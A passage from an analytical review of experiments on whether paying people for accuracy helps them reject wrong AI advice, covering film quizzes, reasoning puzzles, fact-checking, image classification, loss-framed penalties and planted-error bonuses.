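The studies also differ in what people knew about the aid's mistakes. Someone who is told that a formula is right 70% of the time can expect it to be wrong for about 6 of the 20 students, and a bonus gives her a reason to look for them. Sieck and Arkes discuss a similar problem for doctors. An aid may be right for 87% of patients when an unaided doctor is right for 74%, but the doctor can't tell whether the aid is wrong about the patient in front of her. Participants in the apartment study got a description of the expert-assisted model's data and inputs, but no error rate. An experiment could test this explanation by offering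 the same aid with and without its accuracy figure, at two levels of pay.

A percentage may also be a poor way to persuade people. In *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) showed participants a short video about evidence-based decision making before they predicted people's performance. The video increased their use of a decision rule.

Feedback could make people follow an aid more or less. Arkes and colleagues suggested that people who learn the right answer after each prediction tend to change strategy after an error. If the best available rule is wrong 30% of the time, they will keep getting reasons to abandon it. Pay could strengthen this tendency. In an experiment that Camerer and Hogarth review, people learned to predict an outcome from two clues. Under a lenient scoring system, those who were paid for points scored higher than those who were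 not (358 against 288). When the scoring punished errors harshly, the group paid for points scored lower (301 against 319), apparently because they kept experimenting.

However, with enough practice, people can also learn to stick to a simple rule when they are paid for accuracy. In one classic task, a person bets repeatedly on which of two lights will come on. The best strategy is always to bet on the more frequent light, but people tend to switch between them. In one study, participants bet on the more frequent light 70% of the time without pay, 77% with a reward for correct bets and 93% at higher stakes. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets because the task is boring, and put up with more boredom when there is more to earn. This result counts against the idea that money generally makes people try to beat a good rule.

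In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, participants predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. They were paid for accuracy and given clear feedback, and they became more willing to use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Because the experiment combined practice, feedback and pay, we can't tell how much of the change was due to pay.

The early drops in accuracy may also have been partly chance. Ashton's result rests on a difference of a third of a bond, and the honours result on roughly one prediction or less. The apartment study had nearly 1,500 participants, so it could measure small effects much more precisely. But Arkes and colleagues also found that paid participants used the formula less, and Camerer and Hogarth's summary doesn't give enough detail to judge how reliable that difference was.

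Attitudes to algorithms may have changed as well. In 1987, doctors in one emergency room had a formula that was very good at identifying patients with acute heart disease. Once its use became optional, they applied it to only 2.8% of patients. Lives depended on those decisions, so high stakes alone were not enough to make people use a good aid. You, Yang and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, found across five experiments that people mostly followed advice from an algorithm more than identical advice from a human. But these studies differ in much more than their dates, so repeating the honours experiment today with the same formula and 10-cent reward would be a fairer test of whether people have changed.

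## Does paying for accuracy help people reject wrong advice?

In the Airbnb experiment, the model's advice was usually better than people's own estimates, so following it more closely was generally sensible. A useful bonus would lead people to reject a machine's wrong advice without making them reject its correct advice too. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. In two, people resisted wrong answers more often when money depended on accuracy, although one of these also gave people feedback. In two others, a bonus made no clear difference.

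### A quiz with advice that was almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model, and the researchers had picked questions that this model usually got wrong. When asked about a Toyota, for example, it named a Fiat or an Alfa Romeo.

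The researchers stored three of the model's answers to each question and showed participants one at random. Two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and white football shirts, match the paper's list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied all the advice could therefore expect to get at most about 11% right.

In the first two experiments, no money depended on the answers. People without advice said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, while those who could ask for advice gave that answer to only 6% and 3%.

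Studies 2 to 4, with 812, 843 and 853 participants, added payment for accuracy. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. In Studies 2 and 3, people had to ask for the advice, but in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Studies 3 and 4 also reminded people of the payment rule at every question.

| | No advice, no stakes | No advice, stakes | Advice, no stakes | Advice, stakes |
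|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| **"I don't know"** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often: 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. People with access to advice also got more answers right in all three studies. Asking less often can't be the only reason for the improvement, because in Study 4 everyone in the advice groups saw the advice and the share of correct answers still doubled.

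In Study 4, incentives raised accuracy from 7% to 14% among people with advice and left it at 27% among people without it. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, stating that incentives improve accuracy when advice is unavailable.

Paying for accuracy offset only part of the harm from wrong advice. In Study 4, seeing the advice reduced correct answers by 20 percentage points without stakes and by 13 points with them. Under the payment rule, participants with advice would have lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for those without it. Participants could have avoided any loss by answering "I don't know" to every question.

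Participants may have kept answering because they overestimated their chance of being right. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, participants who received advice and had money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, but got only 17% of the questions right. If they treated that rating as a probability, they would have expected to earn almost 5 cents per answer.

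Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of weakening in any of the three studies. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by about 6 points among people with advice, roughly as much as among people without it. But the rate among people with advice remained very low, because it was only 1% or 2% without stakes.

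The "I don't know" rates suggest that stakes made people ignore the advice selectively, rather than on some questions whether or not they knew the answer. In Study 4, participants with advice would have reached 14% correct if stakes had made them answer a little over a third of the questions as though they had seen no advice. But people without advice often said "I don't know", so this would also have raised the "I don't know" rate to about 15%, twice the actual figure. The same calculation predicts too many "I don't know" answers in Studies 2 and 3. Perhaps people ignored the advice mainly when they had an answer of their own, although some may have rejected it and guessed.

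The researchers didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If stakes had led many people to search online, people without advice should have improved too. They improved in Study 2 but not in Studies 3 and 4, so in those two studies the gain probably came mostly from what people already knew.

Since the advice was nearly always wrong, these experiments don't show whether stakes made people better at distinguishing wrong advice from right. Someone who became suspicious of all the model's answers would also have scored higher. The questions also don't show how reliable AI models are in general. Marcoccia and colleagues tried several leading commercial models, which all failed on the question about the car but often answered the others correctly.

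### Pay combined with feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an assistant that was right about half the time, so they could measure how people responded to both right and wrong advice. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A classic puzzle of this type asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

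Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT on six of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants had no assistant for the remaining puzzle, which came at a random point.

The third experiment had 450 participants. People in one group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The control group got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

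| | Control | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they replaced its answer with the right one 37% of the time and with another wrong one about 5% of the time.

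The rejection rates cover only puzzles on which people chose to consult the assistant. If the treatment changed who consulted it, or on which puzzles, the two groups' rates come from somewhat different people and puzzles. The accuracy figures include everyone, so they don't have this problem, and they also show a clear benefit.

It is impossible to tell how much of this benefit came from the money, because feedback alone could have taught people that the assistant made mistakes. If the assistant was wrong half the time, it had a 7 in 8 chance of making at least one error in the first three puzzles on which it was available. Anyone who followed that wrong advice would have immediately learned that it was wrong. To separate the two causes, an experiment would need two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only feedback.

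The treatment also made people much better at solving the puzzle they did without an assistant. They may have rejected more wrong advice only because they solved more of the puzzles themselves. Participants were told not to use other aids, but a bonus also gave them more reason to break this rule.

Wrong advice still made people less accurate than they were without the assistant. The drop was about 12 percentage points in the control group and about 19 points with pay and feedback. Accuracy without the assistant is based on only one puzzle per person, so the larger drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm.

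Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Their experiment can't always distinguish this from a mistake made after some thought. For example, someone might work through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrive at the wrong answer of 10 cents, and then see the assistant give the same answer. She has done some thinking, even though she follows wrong advice.

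### Two bonuses that made no clear difference

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a bonus in a more realistic task. Participants checked the factual accuracy of sentences from Google's Gemini model and could search the web. Some also had an AI fact-checking assistant. The full version of the assistant showed search results, quoted evidence, its reasoning and a verdict. A simpler version showed only the search results and evidence.

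The comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on 60.5% of them and was less accurate than people working alone. Participants in the bonus groups could earn extra pay equal to their hourly rate if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

The bonus didn't reliably change overall accuracy in any condition. People working alone were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it. With the search results and evidence, accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. With the full assistant, accuracy was 69.8% without the bonus and slightly lower with it.

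People working alone did improve on the sentences the assistant got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that extra effort can help people with some of these sentences.

The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the full assistant. Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by comparing accuracy with and without the assistant on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Seeing the full assistant cut the odds of rating these sentences correctly by just over half without the bonus and by about two-thirds with it. The reduction was larger with the bonus at least partly because the bonus improved the accuracy of people working alone. The simpler version caused no detectable over-reliance, with or without the bonus.

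Jain and colleagues ran the unassisted bonus group alongside the main experiments but ran the two assisted bonus groups a week later, which makes these results harder to interpret. The later groups could have differed from the earlier ones for reasons unrelated to pay. People in this pool became more accurate with practice over the course of the project, so the delay might have made the bonus look more effective than it was. But other differences, such as who signed up that week, could have hidden a benefit.

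The groups were also fairly small, averaging 72 people in the main experiments. The results are uncertain enough that the experiment could have missed a real improvement of four or five percentage points. It is therefore better evidence against a large benefit than against any benefit at all.

The bonus seemed to make people work more slowly, by about the same amount with and without the assistant. This suggests that they tried harder without becoming more accurate overall. They already had other reasons to take care, because the instructions explained why fact-checking matters and asked them to put quality ahead of quantity.

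*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had a much larger sample of 2,784 people. Each person checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. They told half of the participants beforehand that the most accurate 10% would each receive £0.75.

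This bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. People in the bonus group marked only slightly more figures as wrong, including some that were right. With so many participants, the experiment would probably have detected a substantial improvement.

Beck and colleagues suggest that the prize may have been too small or seemed out of reach. It averaged 7.5p per person in the bonus group, or less than a penny for each table, which took people about a minute. The researchers also suspect that many participants were already doing their best. Some sent messages expressing interest in the task, and people often spent longer on it than the researchers had expected.

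People caught some types of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category, and only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about which emissions counted. In another table, the figure was right, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

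The bonus could not help much because people already caught most of the errors they could find by looking closely, and the others required an understanding of emissions accounting that many participants lacked. The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so in principle people could have used them to find these errors, but applying a rule to an unfamiliar table is harder than reading it.

Adding a little work had a clearer effect than offering the prize. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong, as expected if they were weighing effort against the benefit of a correction. They were also less likely to mark correct figures as wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

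### Can extra effort reveal the error?

How much a bonus helps should depend on how often checking works. Suppose that advice is wrong 30% of the time, and that checking it takes effort a user values at a penny. If a check has an 80% chance of exposing an error and leading to the right answer, it raises her chance of being right by 24 percentage points (0.3 × 0.8), so checking is worthwhile for any bonus above about 4p. If that chance is only 20%, the bonus has to be above about 17p.

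The larger bonus also achieves less. A 20p bonus makes it worth the user's while to check every recommendation, whether checks usually work or usually fail. If 30 of 100 recommendations are wrong, she corrects 24 of them if checks usually work but only 6 if they usually fail. This assumes that checking never leads her to reject correct advice, which may be too optimistic for the emissions task.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier experiments using a task in which checking worked well. People chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In one experiment with 114 participants, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

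People solved mazes with suggestions from an AI, which in some versions also highlighted its proposed path. They could then spot a wrong suggestion if the line went through a wall. This explanation reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone, but not in the smaller ones. In other experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check, as a highlighted line is compared with a list of written directions.

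The five sets of experiments differed in several ways that could affect the result:

| Study | Task | Bonus | Feedback during the task | Could people check the advice? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details | Gain or lose $0.10 per answer | None | Only from memory or by looking it up | More correct answers with bad advice; "I don't know" still rare |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | $0.20 and a lottery entry per correct answer | After every answer | Yes, by working through the puzzle | Rejection of wrong advice rose from 20% to 42% |
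| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking | Extra payment equal to the hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy | None | Sometimes, by searching the web | No reliable change in overall accuracy; over-reliance did not fall |
| Beck and colleagues | Emissions figures | £0.75 for the top 10% | None | Usually for misread figures, less often for errors about the rules | No meaningful change |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Mazes | Reward per correct answer, at different levels | In training only | Yes, by tracing the path | Over-reliance fell as the reward rose |

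Incentives helped people reject wrong advice in the puzzles and mazes, where most people could find an error by thinking or looking carefully. They had no clear overall benefit in the fact-checking and emissions tasks, where finding some errors required good sources or specialist knowledge. So far, these results fit the idea that incentives help only when effort can reveal the error.

The film quiz is an exception. Thinking harder can't help people who haven't seen a film answer questions about its details, such as the colour of a turtle, but stakes still led to more correct answers. Participants' memories were more reliable than the model, so they could do better by relying on themselves, even without finding errors in its advice. The acceptance rule implies that if the model had been more accurate than they were, relying more on their own judgement would have made them do worse.

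Paying for accuracy doesn't always help people reject wrong advice, even when they could find the error themselves. In the fact-checking experiment, the bonus helped people working alone to judge the sentences that the assistant got wrong, so extra effort could evidently expose some of its mistakes. But the bonus did not reduce the harm from wrong advice when people saw the full assistant. They may have spent the extra time reading its argument instead of looking for other evidence, although the experiment can't confirm this.

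People also need enough time to find the right answer. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 6% of the time, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer 14% of the time. A bonus for accuracy might make people under this time pressure more suspicious of the advice without helping them find a better answer.

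The way people were paid could instead explain the overall pattern. Incentives helped in the three experiments that paid people for each correct answer, but had no clear benefit in the two that paid only those who reached a target or finished near the top. With the second kind of bonus, correcting one more error may earn a person nothing.

The fact-checking bonus could be uncertain even for people who worked harder. Suppose someone rates 36 sentences and has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Her chance of reaching the 80% target is about 11%. If working harder raises her chance of getting each sentence right to 75%, her chance of reaching the target rises to about 29%. The extra effort more than doubles her chance of earning the bonus, but she probably still won't get it.

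The mazes would be a good way to compare the two explanations. Researchers could vary whether the AI highlights its path, and pay some people for each correct answer and others only for finishing in the top 10%. If checking matters more, both kinds of bonus should work better when the path is visible. If the payment rule matters more, paying for each answer should reduce over-reliance even when the path is hidden.

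## Does it matter what the payment rewards and how it is framed?

In most of the experiments so far, participants earned a bonus for a correct final answer, however they reached it. An employer could instead pay people for working without the machine, answering quickly or catching the machine's errors, and could describe the same money as something to win or something to lose. *Incentive-Tuning* points out that designing a bonus means choosing which behaviour to encourage as well as how much to pay.

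### Paying people to solve problems themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* derived a bonus for independent work from its version of the acceptance rule, then tested that bonus. The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photos into 16 categories. For each photo, the screen showed the AI's answer and its approximate confidence. Participants could accept that answer or classify the photo themselves on a second screen, which showed the 16 categories but not the AI's answer.

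The researchers picked ten images on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have got about half the images right.

Each of the three groups had 60 people, who could earn up to £1.80 on top of a £1 fee. The baseline group earned 6p for any right answer. In the "static" group, a right answer earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if the participant had chosen to solve the image. The "dynamic" group also earned 3p for a right answer, but its bonus was 6p and applied only to the half of the images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

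| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting right advice | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for a right answer after choosing "solve" | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI's confidence was low, otherwise 3p |
| Advice accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose "solve" but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images classified in five minutes | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

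Both bonuses made people accept much less advice, but accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because many people chose "solve" and then gave the AI's answer anyway (fifth row of the table).

The static bonus let participants earn more by choosing "solve" and then giving the AI's answer. Suppose the AI labels a photo "bear" with 70% confidence, and that confidence is accurate. Accepting the answer earns 2.1p on average. Choosing "solve" and then clicking "bear" earns 4.2p, for a second or two of extra work. The formula for the ideal bonus doesn't account for this option, because it is based on the assumption that anyone who chooses to solve an image ignores the AI. Some participants said they had chosen "solve" for the money even when they agreed with the AI.

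Some people reached these matching answers on their own. Someone who recognises a bear without help will give the same answer as the AI if the AI is right. In the baseline group, that person would probably accept the advice when they agree with it, but the static bonus gives them a reason to press the other button.

The results for each type of image suggest that the AI supplied many of the answers:

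| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice accepted** | | | |
| People and AI equally good | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Correct answers** | | | |
| People and AI equally good | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

On the images where the AI did better, people in the static group accepted its advice only 30% of the time but got 84% right. So they must have got at least 54% of these images right after choosing "solve", which is about three quarters of the ones they chose to solve. That would be surprisingly good for people working alone, since the researchers had picked images on which earlier volunteers without an AI mostly disagreed.

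*When Thinking Pays Off* treats the drop in accepted advice on these images as under-reliance, and so as a drawback of the bonuses, but both bonus groups made slightly fewer mistakes. They should have made more if they had been turning down good advice.

The bonuses had a large effect on which button people pressed, but a rough calculation suggests they may have had very little effect on how often people's final answers matched the AI's. There were ten images of each type, so averaging the acceptance rates for the three types gives overall estimates of 48% for the baseline group, 21% for the static group and 33% for the dynamic group. The copying rates appear to be shares of the images that people chose to solve. If so, the final answer matched the AI's about 57% of the time in the baseline group, 57% in the static group and 54% in the dynamic group. If the copying rates are instead shares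 of all images, the three totals are all about 65%.

### Did the dynamic bonus make people more accurate?

The paper concludes that the dynamic bonus improved accuracy and the static bonus reduced it, and reports both effects as highly significant. These claims depend on an unusual way of weighting the data.

Accuracy in the dynamic and baseline groups differed by one percentage point. This is a standardised effect size (the difference relative to how much participants vary) of about 0.09. The static bonus had an effect of about 0.10 in the other direction. With 60 people in each group, an effect must be about 0.36 to reach significance in an ordinary test.

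The researchers gave more weight to participants whose scores they could estimate more precisely, which is reasonable because some people classified more images than others. But they seem to have used the weights in the test as if they were numbers of people. A participant who classified 25 images and got 64% right would have a weight of 25/(0.64 × 0.36), or about 109. Sixty such participants would have a combined weight of about 6,500. The test statistic reported for the dynamic bonus is about what one would expect from a study with 6,700 people in each group.

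The most encouraging result is that, on images where people did better than the AI, accuracy was 57.3% in the dynamic group and 49.9% in the baseline group. This is the improvement the bonus was meant to produce. The effect size was 0.25, so the difference wouldn't be statistically significant in an ordinary test. It may well be real, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

*When Thinking Pays Off* also argues that the dynamic bonus worked by directing effort to the right images, because accuracy rose significantly only on images where the bonus was available. But accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points on those images and 1.0 points on the others, so there is no real sign that the bonus helped more where it applied.

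The evidence for the fall in accepted advice is much stronger. The effect size was 1.3 for the dynamic bonus and 1.6 for the static one, so the fall would easily pass an ordinary significance test. The weighting probably exaggerates its size, though, because someone who accepted the advice on 1 of 25 images gets more than six times the weight of someone who accepted it on half of them. This pulls the average towards people who almost never accepted advice, which would explain why the overall figures of 13% and 20% are well below the averages of 21% and 33% across the three types of image.

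An employer might also care about how much work gets done. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images classified gives about 16.3 right answers per person in the baseline group, 17.0 with the static bonus and 15.4 with the dynamic bonus. The dynamic bonus therefore produced the highest accuracy but the fewest right answers in five minutes. People in that group also reported a higher mental workload, which may have slowed them down. Trading output for accuracy might make sense for medical scans, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but not for sorting holiday photos.

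### Does it help to threaten a loss?

The static scheme paid 6p for solving an image correctly and 3p for correctly accepting the AI's answer. The researchers called the difference a bonus for independent work, but they could have described the same payments as including a 3p fine for taking advice. People often dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount, so calling it a fine might have had a stronger effect.

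Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, put people under pressure by threatening them with losing money. In their experiment, 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 24 reviews, they gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. They had no stake in the hotels and no special skill at the task. The AI was right on exactly half the reviews, but participants didn't know this.

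Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules:

- $0.50 for each right answer.
- $0.50 for each right answer, and a loss of $0.80 for each wrong one.
- $0.50 for each right answer given within 30 seconds.

Haduong and Smith measured how people used the AI's advice with two scores devised by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the right answer when their first answer is wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their first answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Low relative AI reliance means people rely on the AI too little, and low relative self-reliance means they rely on it too much.

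Suppose Cara judges eight reviews, and the AI is right on four of them.

| | Reviews | What Cara does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, Cara right at first | 2 | Keeps both answers | Not counted |
| AI right, Cara wrong at first | 2 | Switches on one | Relative AI reliance: 1/2 |
| AI wrong, Cara right at first | 2 | Keeps both answers | Relative self-reliance: 2/2 |
| AI wrong, Cara wrong at first | 2 | Keeps both answers | Not counted |

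Cara gets five reviews right. She never gives up a right answer because of the AI's advice, but she once keeps a wrong answer when the AI's is right. If she had ignored all the advice, she would have scored 0 for AI reliance and 1 for self-reliance. Following all of it would have reversed the scores.

Both scores are very noisy here because a typical participant had only about two relevant reviews for each score under each payment rule. If Cara changed her mind about one review, her score could move by half the scale. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, says there is still limited research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

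The threat of a loss made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, which suggests they took more care. But final accuracy was 55% with or without the penalty. Before they saw the advice, people were right only 52% to 54% of the time, which is close to guessing, so extra time could do little to help them.

If anything, the penalty made people use the advice less well. Participants who saw no explanation had about 6% lower self-reliance under the penalty. They seem to have given up right answers more often when the AI disagreed with them, perhaps because the threat of a loss made them doubt themselves.

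The penalty's effect depended on the type of explanation people saw. One group saw the words that had most influenced the AI's answer highlighted in the review. With the penalty, this group became somewhat better at switching to correct advice, and its self-reliance didn't change. Another group read a short argument, written by ChatGPT, for the AI's answer. Without the penalty, these arguments seemed to improve both scores. With the penalty, AI reliance fell by about 5% and self-reliance by about 8%.

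Only the 8% drop was clearly larger than chance would produce. Haduong and Smith suspect that the penalty made people more sceptical of ChatGPT's rather generic arguments. Scepticism could explain why people followed good advice less often, but not their lower self-reliance, which means they followed bad advice more often. A simpler possibility is that anxious participants focused more on the arguments. ChatGPT had argued for whatever answer the AI gave, so some arguments defended wrong answers.

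The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing. The penalty raised the difference between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30, so the stakes changed along with the description. It also meant that most people would lose money on their reviews, since breaking even requires about 62% accuracy and someone who is right 55% of the time loses about 8 cents per review on average. But participants were guaranteed at least $20 an hour, so an error may have cost nothing to those whose earnings were already below that.

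A proper test of framing would keep the payments identical. Both groups could answer eight questions, with one group starting with nothing and earning $0.50 for each right answer, and the other starting with $4 and losing $0.50 for each wrong answer. Anyone who got five right would finish with $2.50 in either group.

Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, ran this kind of comparison outside AI, at 294 car dealerships. Some dealerships received their sales bonuses after meeting their targets, while others received them in advance and had to repay them if they missed. Paying in advance appeared to reduce sales, although the estimates were imprecise. An earlier abstract by Pierce reported a drop of 5%, or $45 million in revenue over four months.

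One reason may be that the threat of repayment gave dealerships more incentive to game the targets. A dealership that expects to miss this month's target might delay a sale so that it counts toward next month's. Selling cars is very different from checking an AI's advice, but the result is a good reason not to assume that threatening people with a loss will make them more careful.

### Rewarding a proxy for good judgement

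Employers can't observe careful judgement directly, so they have to reward something they can measure and hope the two go together. The static bonus rewarded people for choosing "solve", and they chose it, often to enter the AI's answer. The time limit in the hotel experiment rewarded quick answers, and people hurried more than they needed to, taking about 20 seconds per review when they had 30. Accuracy fell to 52%, and both reliance scores fell in the groups that saw explanations. One participant reported simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews.

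Changing what is rewarded can also change what people use an AI for. AICPA & CIMA's *Rethinking incentives in the age of AI* (2026) describes experiments in which professionals did creative work with an AI. Those rewarded for originality used it to explore and develop ideas they had helped to define, while those rewarded for overall quality used it more to edit and polish.

Paying users for correct final answers rewards what the employer usually wants, but as an AI improves, the accuracy of those answers becomes a weaker sign of whether the user checked them. Yin, Su and Li (2026) study this problem mathematically in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, building on work by Bastani and Cachon.

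Suppose checking an answer takes effort that a user values at 1p, and always reveals and corrects any error. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of being right by 10 percentage points, so it is worth the effort only if a right answer earns her at least 10p. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reward has to be at least £1, and at 0.1% it has to be at least £10. She earns this reward on every task, including those the AI got right. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of final answers can avoid this problem. A more complicated rule might slow the rise in cost, but the cost of keeping people checking still grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

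Their solution is to plant errors. The employer shows a wrong AI answer on a small share of tasks whose right answer is already known, and pays a bonus to users who correct it. If one task in ten has a planted error and correcting it earns 10p, checking earns a penny per task on average, however good the AI is. It also costs the employer only about a penny per task, even if the AI is almost never wrong. Users have to know that there are planted errors, but not where they are.

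Correcting the AI's mistakes is a much better proxy than pressing "solve", because in most tasks the user has to find the right answer to earn the bonus. But in a yes-or-no task such as spotting fake reviews, a user could collect every bonus by always giving the opposite of the AI's answer. To prevent this, the employer would also need to penalise people for changing right answers to wrong ones. Yin and colleagues' model doesn't cover this possibility, because its users sometimes miss an AI's error but never introduce one of their own.

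Users might also learn to recognise planted errors and check only the answers that resemble them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI made in the past, which should be harder to tell apart from new ones. Planted errors would still make the AI look less accurate than it is. If it is wrong 1% of the time and the employer plants an error in one task in ten, users will see mistakes on about 11% of tasks. They may start to doubt its correct answers too, and an experiment would have to measure how many of those they reject.

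## Do incentives change trust itself or only behaviour?

Under the acceptance rule, a bonus can change how often a user follows a machine without changing her opinion of it. To find out whether opinions change too, researchers have to vary the stakes and ask people how much they trust the system. In most of the experiments that did both, trust ratings hardly changed, even when behaviour did.

### Ten cents per prediction

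*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 1,994 online workers made predictions about 40 real speed daters. For each dater, participants read a profile and predicted whether the person wanted to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

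Everyone received $1.50. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also earned 10 cents for each correct final prediction, or up to $4. Separately, the researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Halfway through, everyone saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

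Yin and colleagues measured behaviour by how often participants' final predictions matched the model's and how often participants switched to its answer after disagreeing with it. At the end, participants also rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model in each half. The bonus had no detectable effect on any of these measures in either half.

The measures were sensitive enough to show that the model's stated accuracy affected both behaviour and ratings, although it mattered less once people had seen the model's actual score. With about 1,000 people in each payment group, the study also had a good chance of detecting a difference between groups as small as an eighth of a standard deviation.

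However, the behavioural measures combine people's responses to right and wrong advice. The model was right about 32 of the 40 daters. If a bonus led someone to follow two more of its right predictions and two fewer of its wrong ones, she would agree with the model as often as before but get four more answers right. The researchers also caution that higher stakes might have an effect, for example when doctors make life-or-death decisions.

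### A longer fall, but the same machine

Researchers in Berlin used virtual reality to create a sense of physical danger. Their 65 participants had to walk along a ramp to repair a transmitter on another planet. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some rounds and 70 metres in others. Before stepping out, participants had to diagnose the atmosphere and apply the right protective coating. If they applied the wrong coating, the ramp could break and they would seem to fall.

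About half of the participants had an aid that gave a full diagnosis, which they could check against instrument readings. The rest had an aid that only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to look at the readings. Participants rated the 70-metre ramp as riskier than the one near the ground, but they trusted their aid equally at both heights. Those with the full diagnosis still checked more readings at 70 metres, where each round took them about 43 seconds, compared with 39 near the ground.

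This combination makes sense because a longer fall makes a mistake worse but doesn't make the aid more likely to be wrong. As with the alarm rule, the same belief can justify different behaviour when the consequences change. But the aid never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether danger helps people catch errors.

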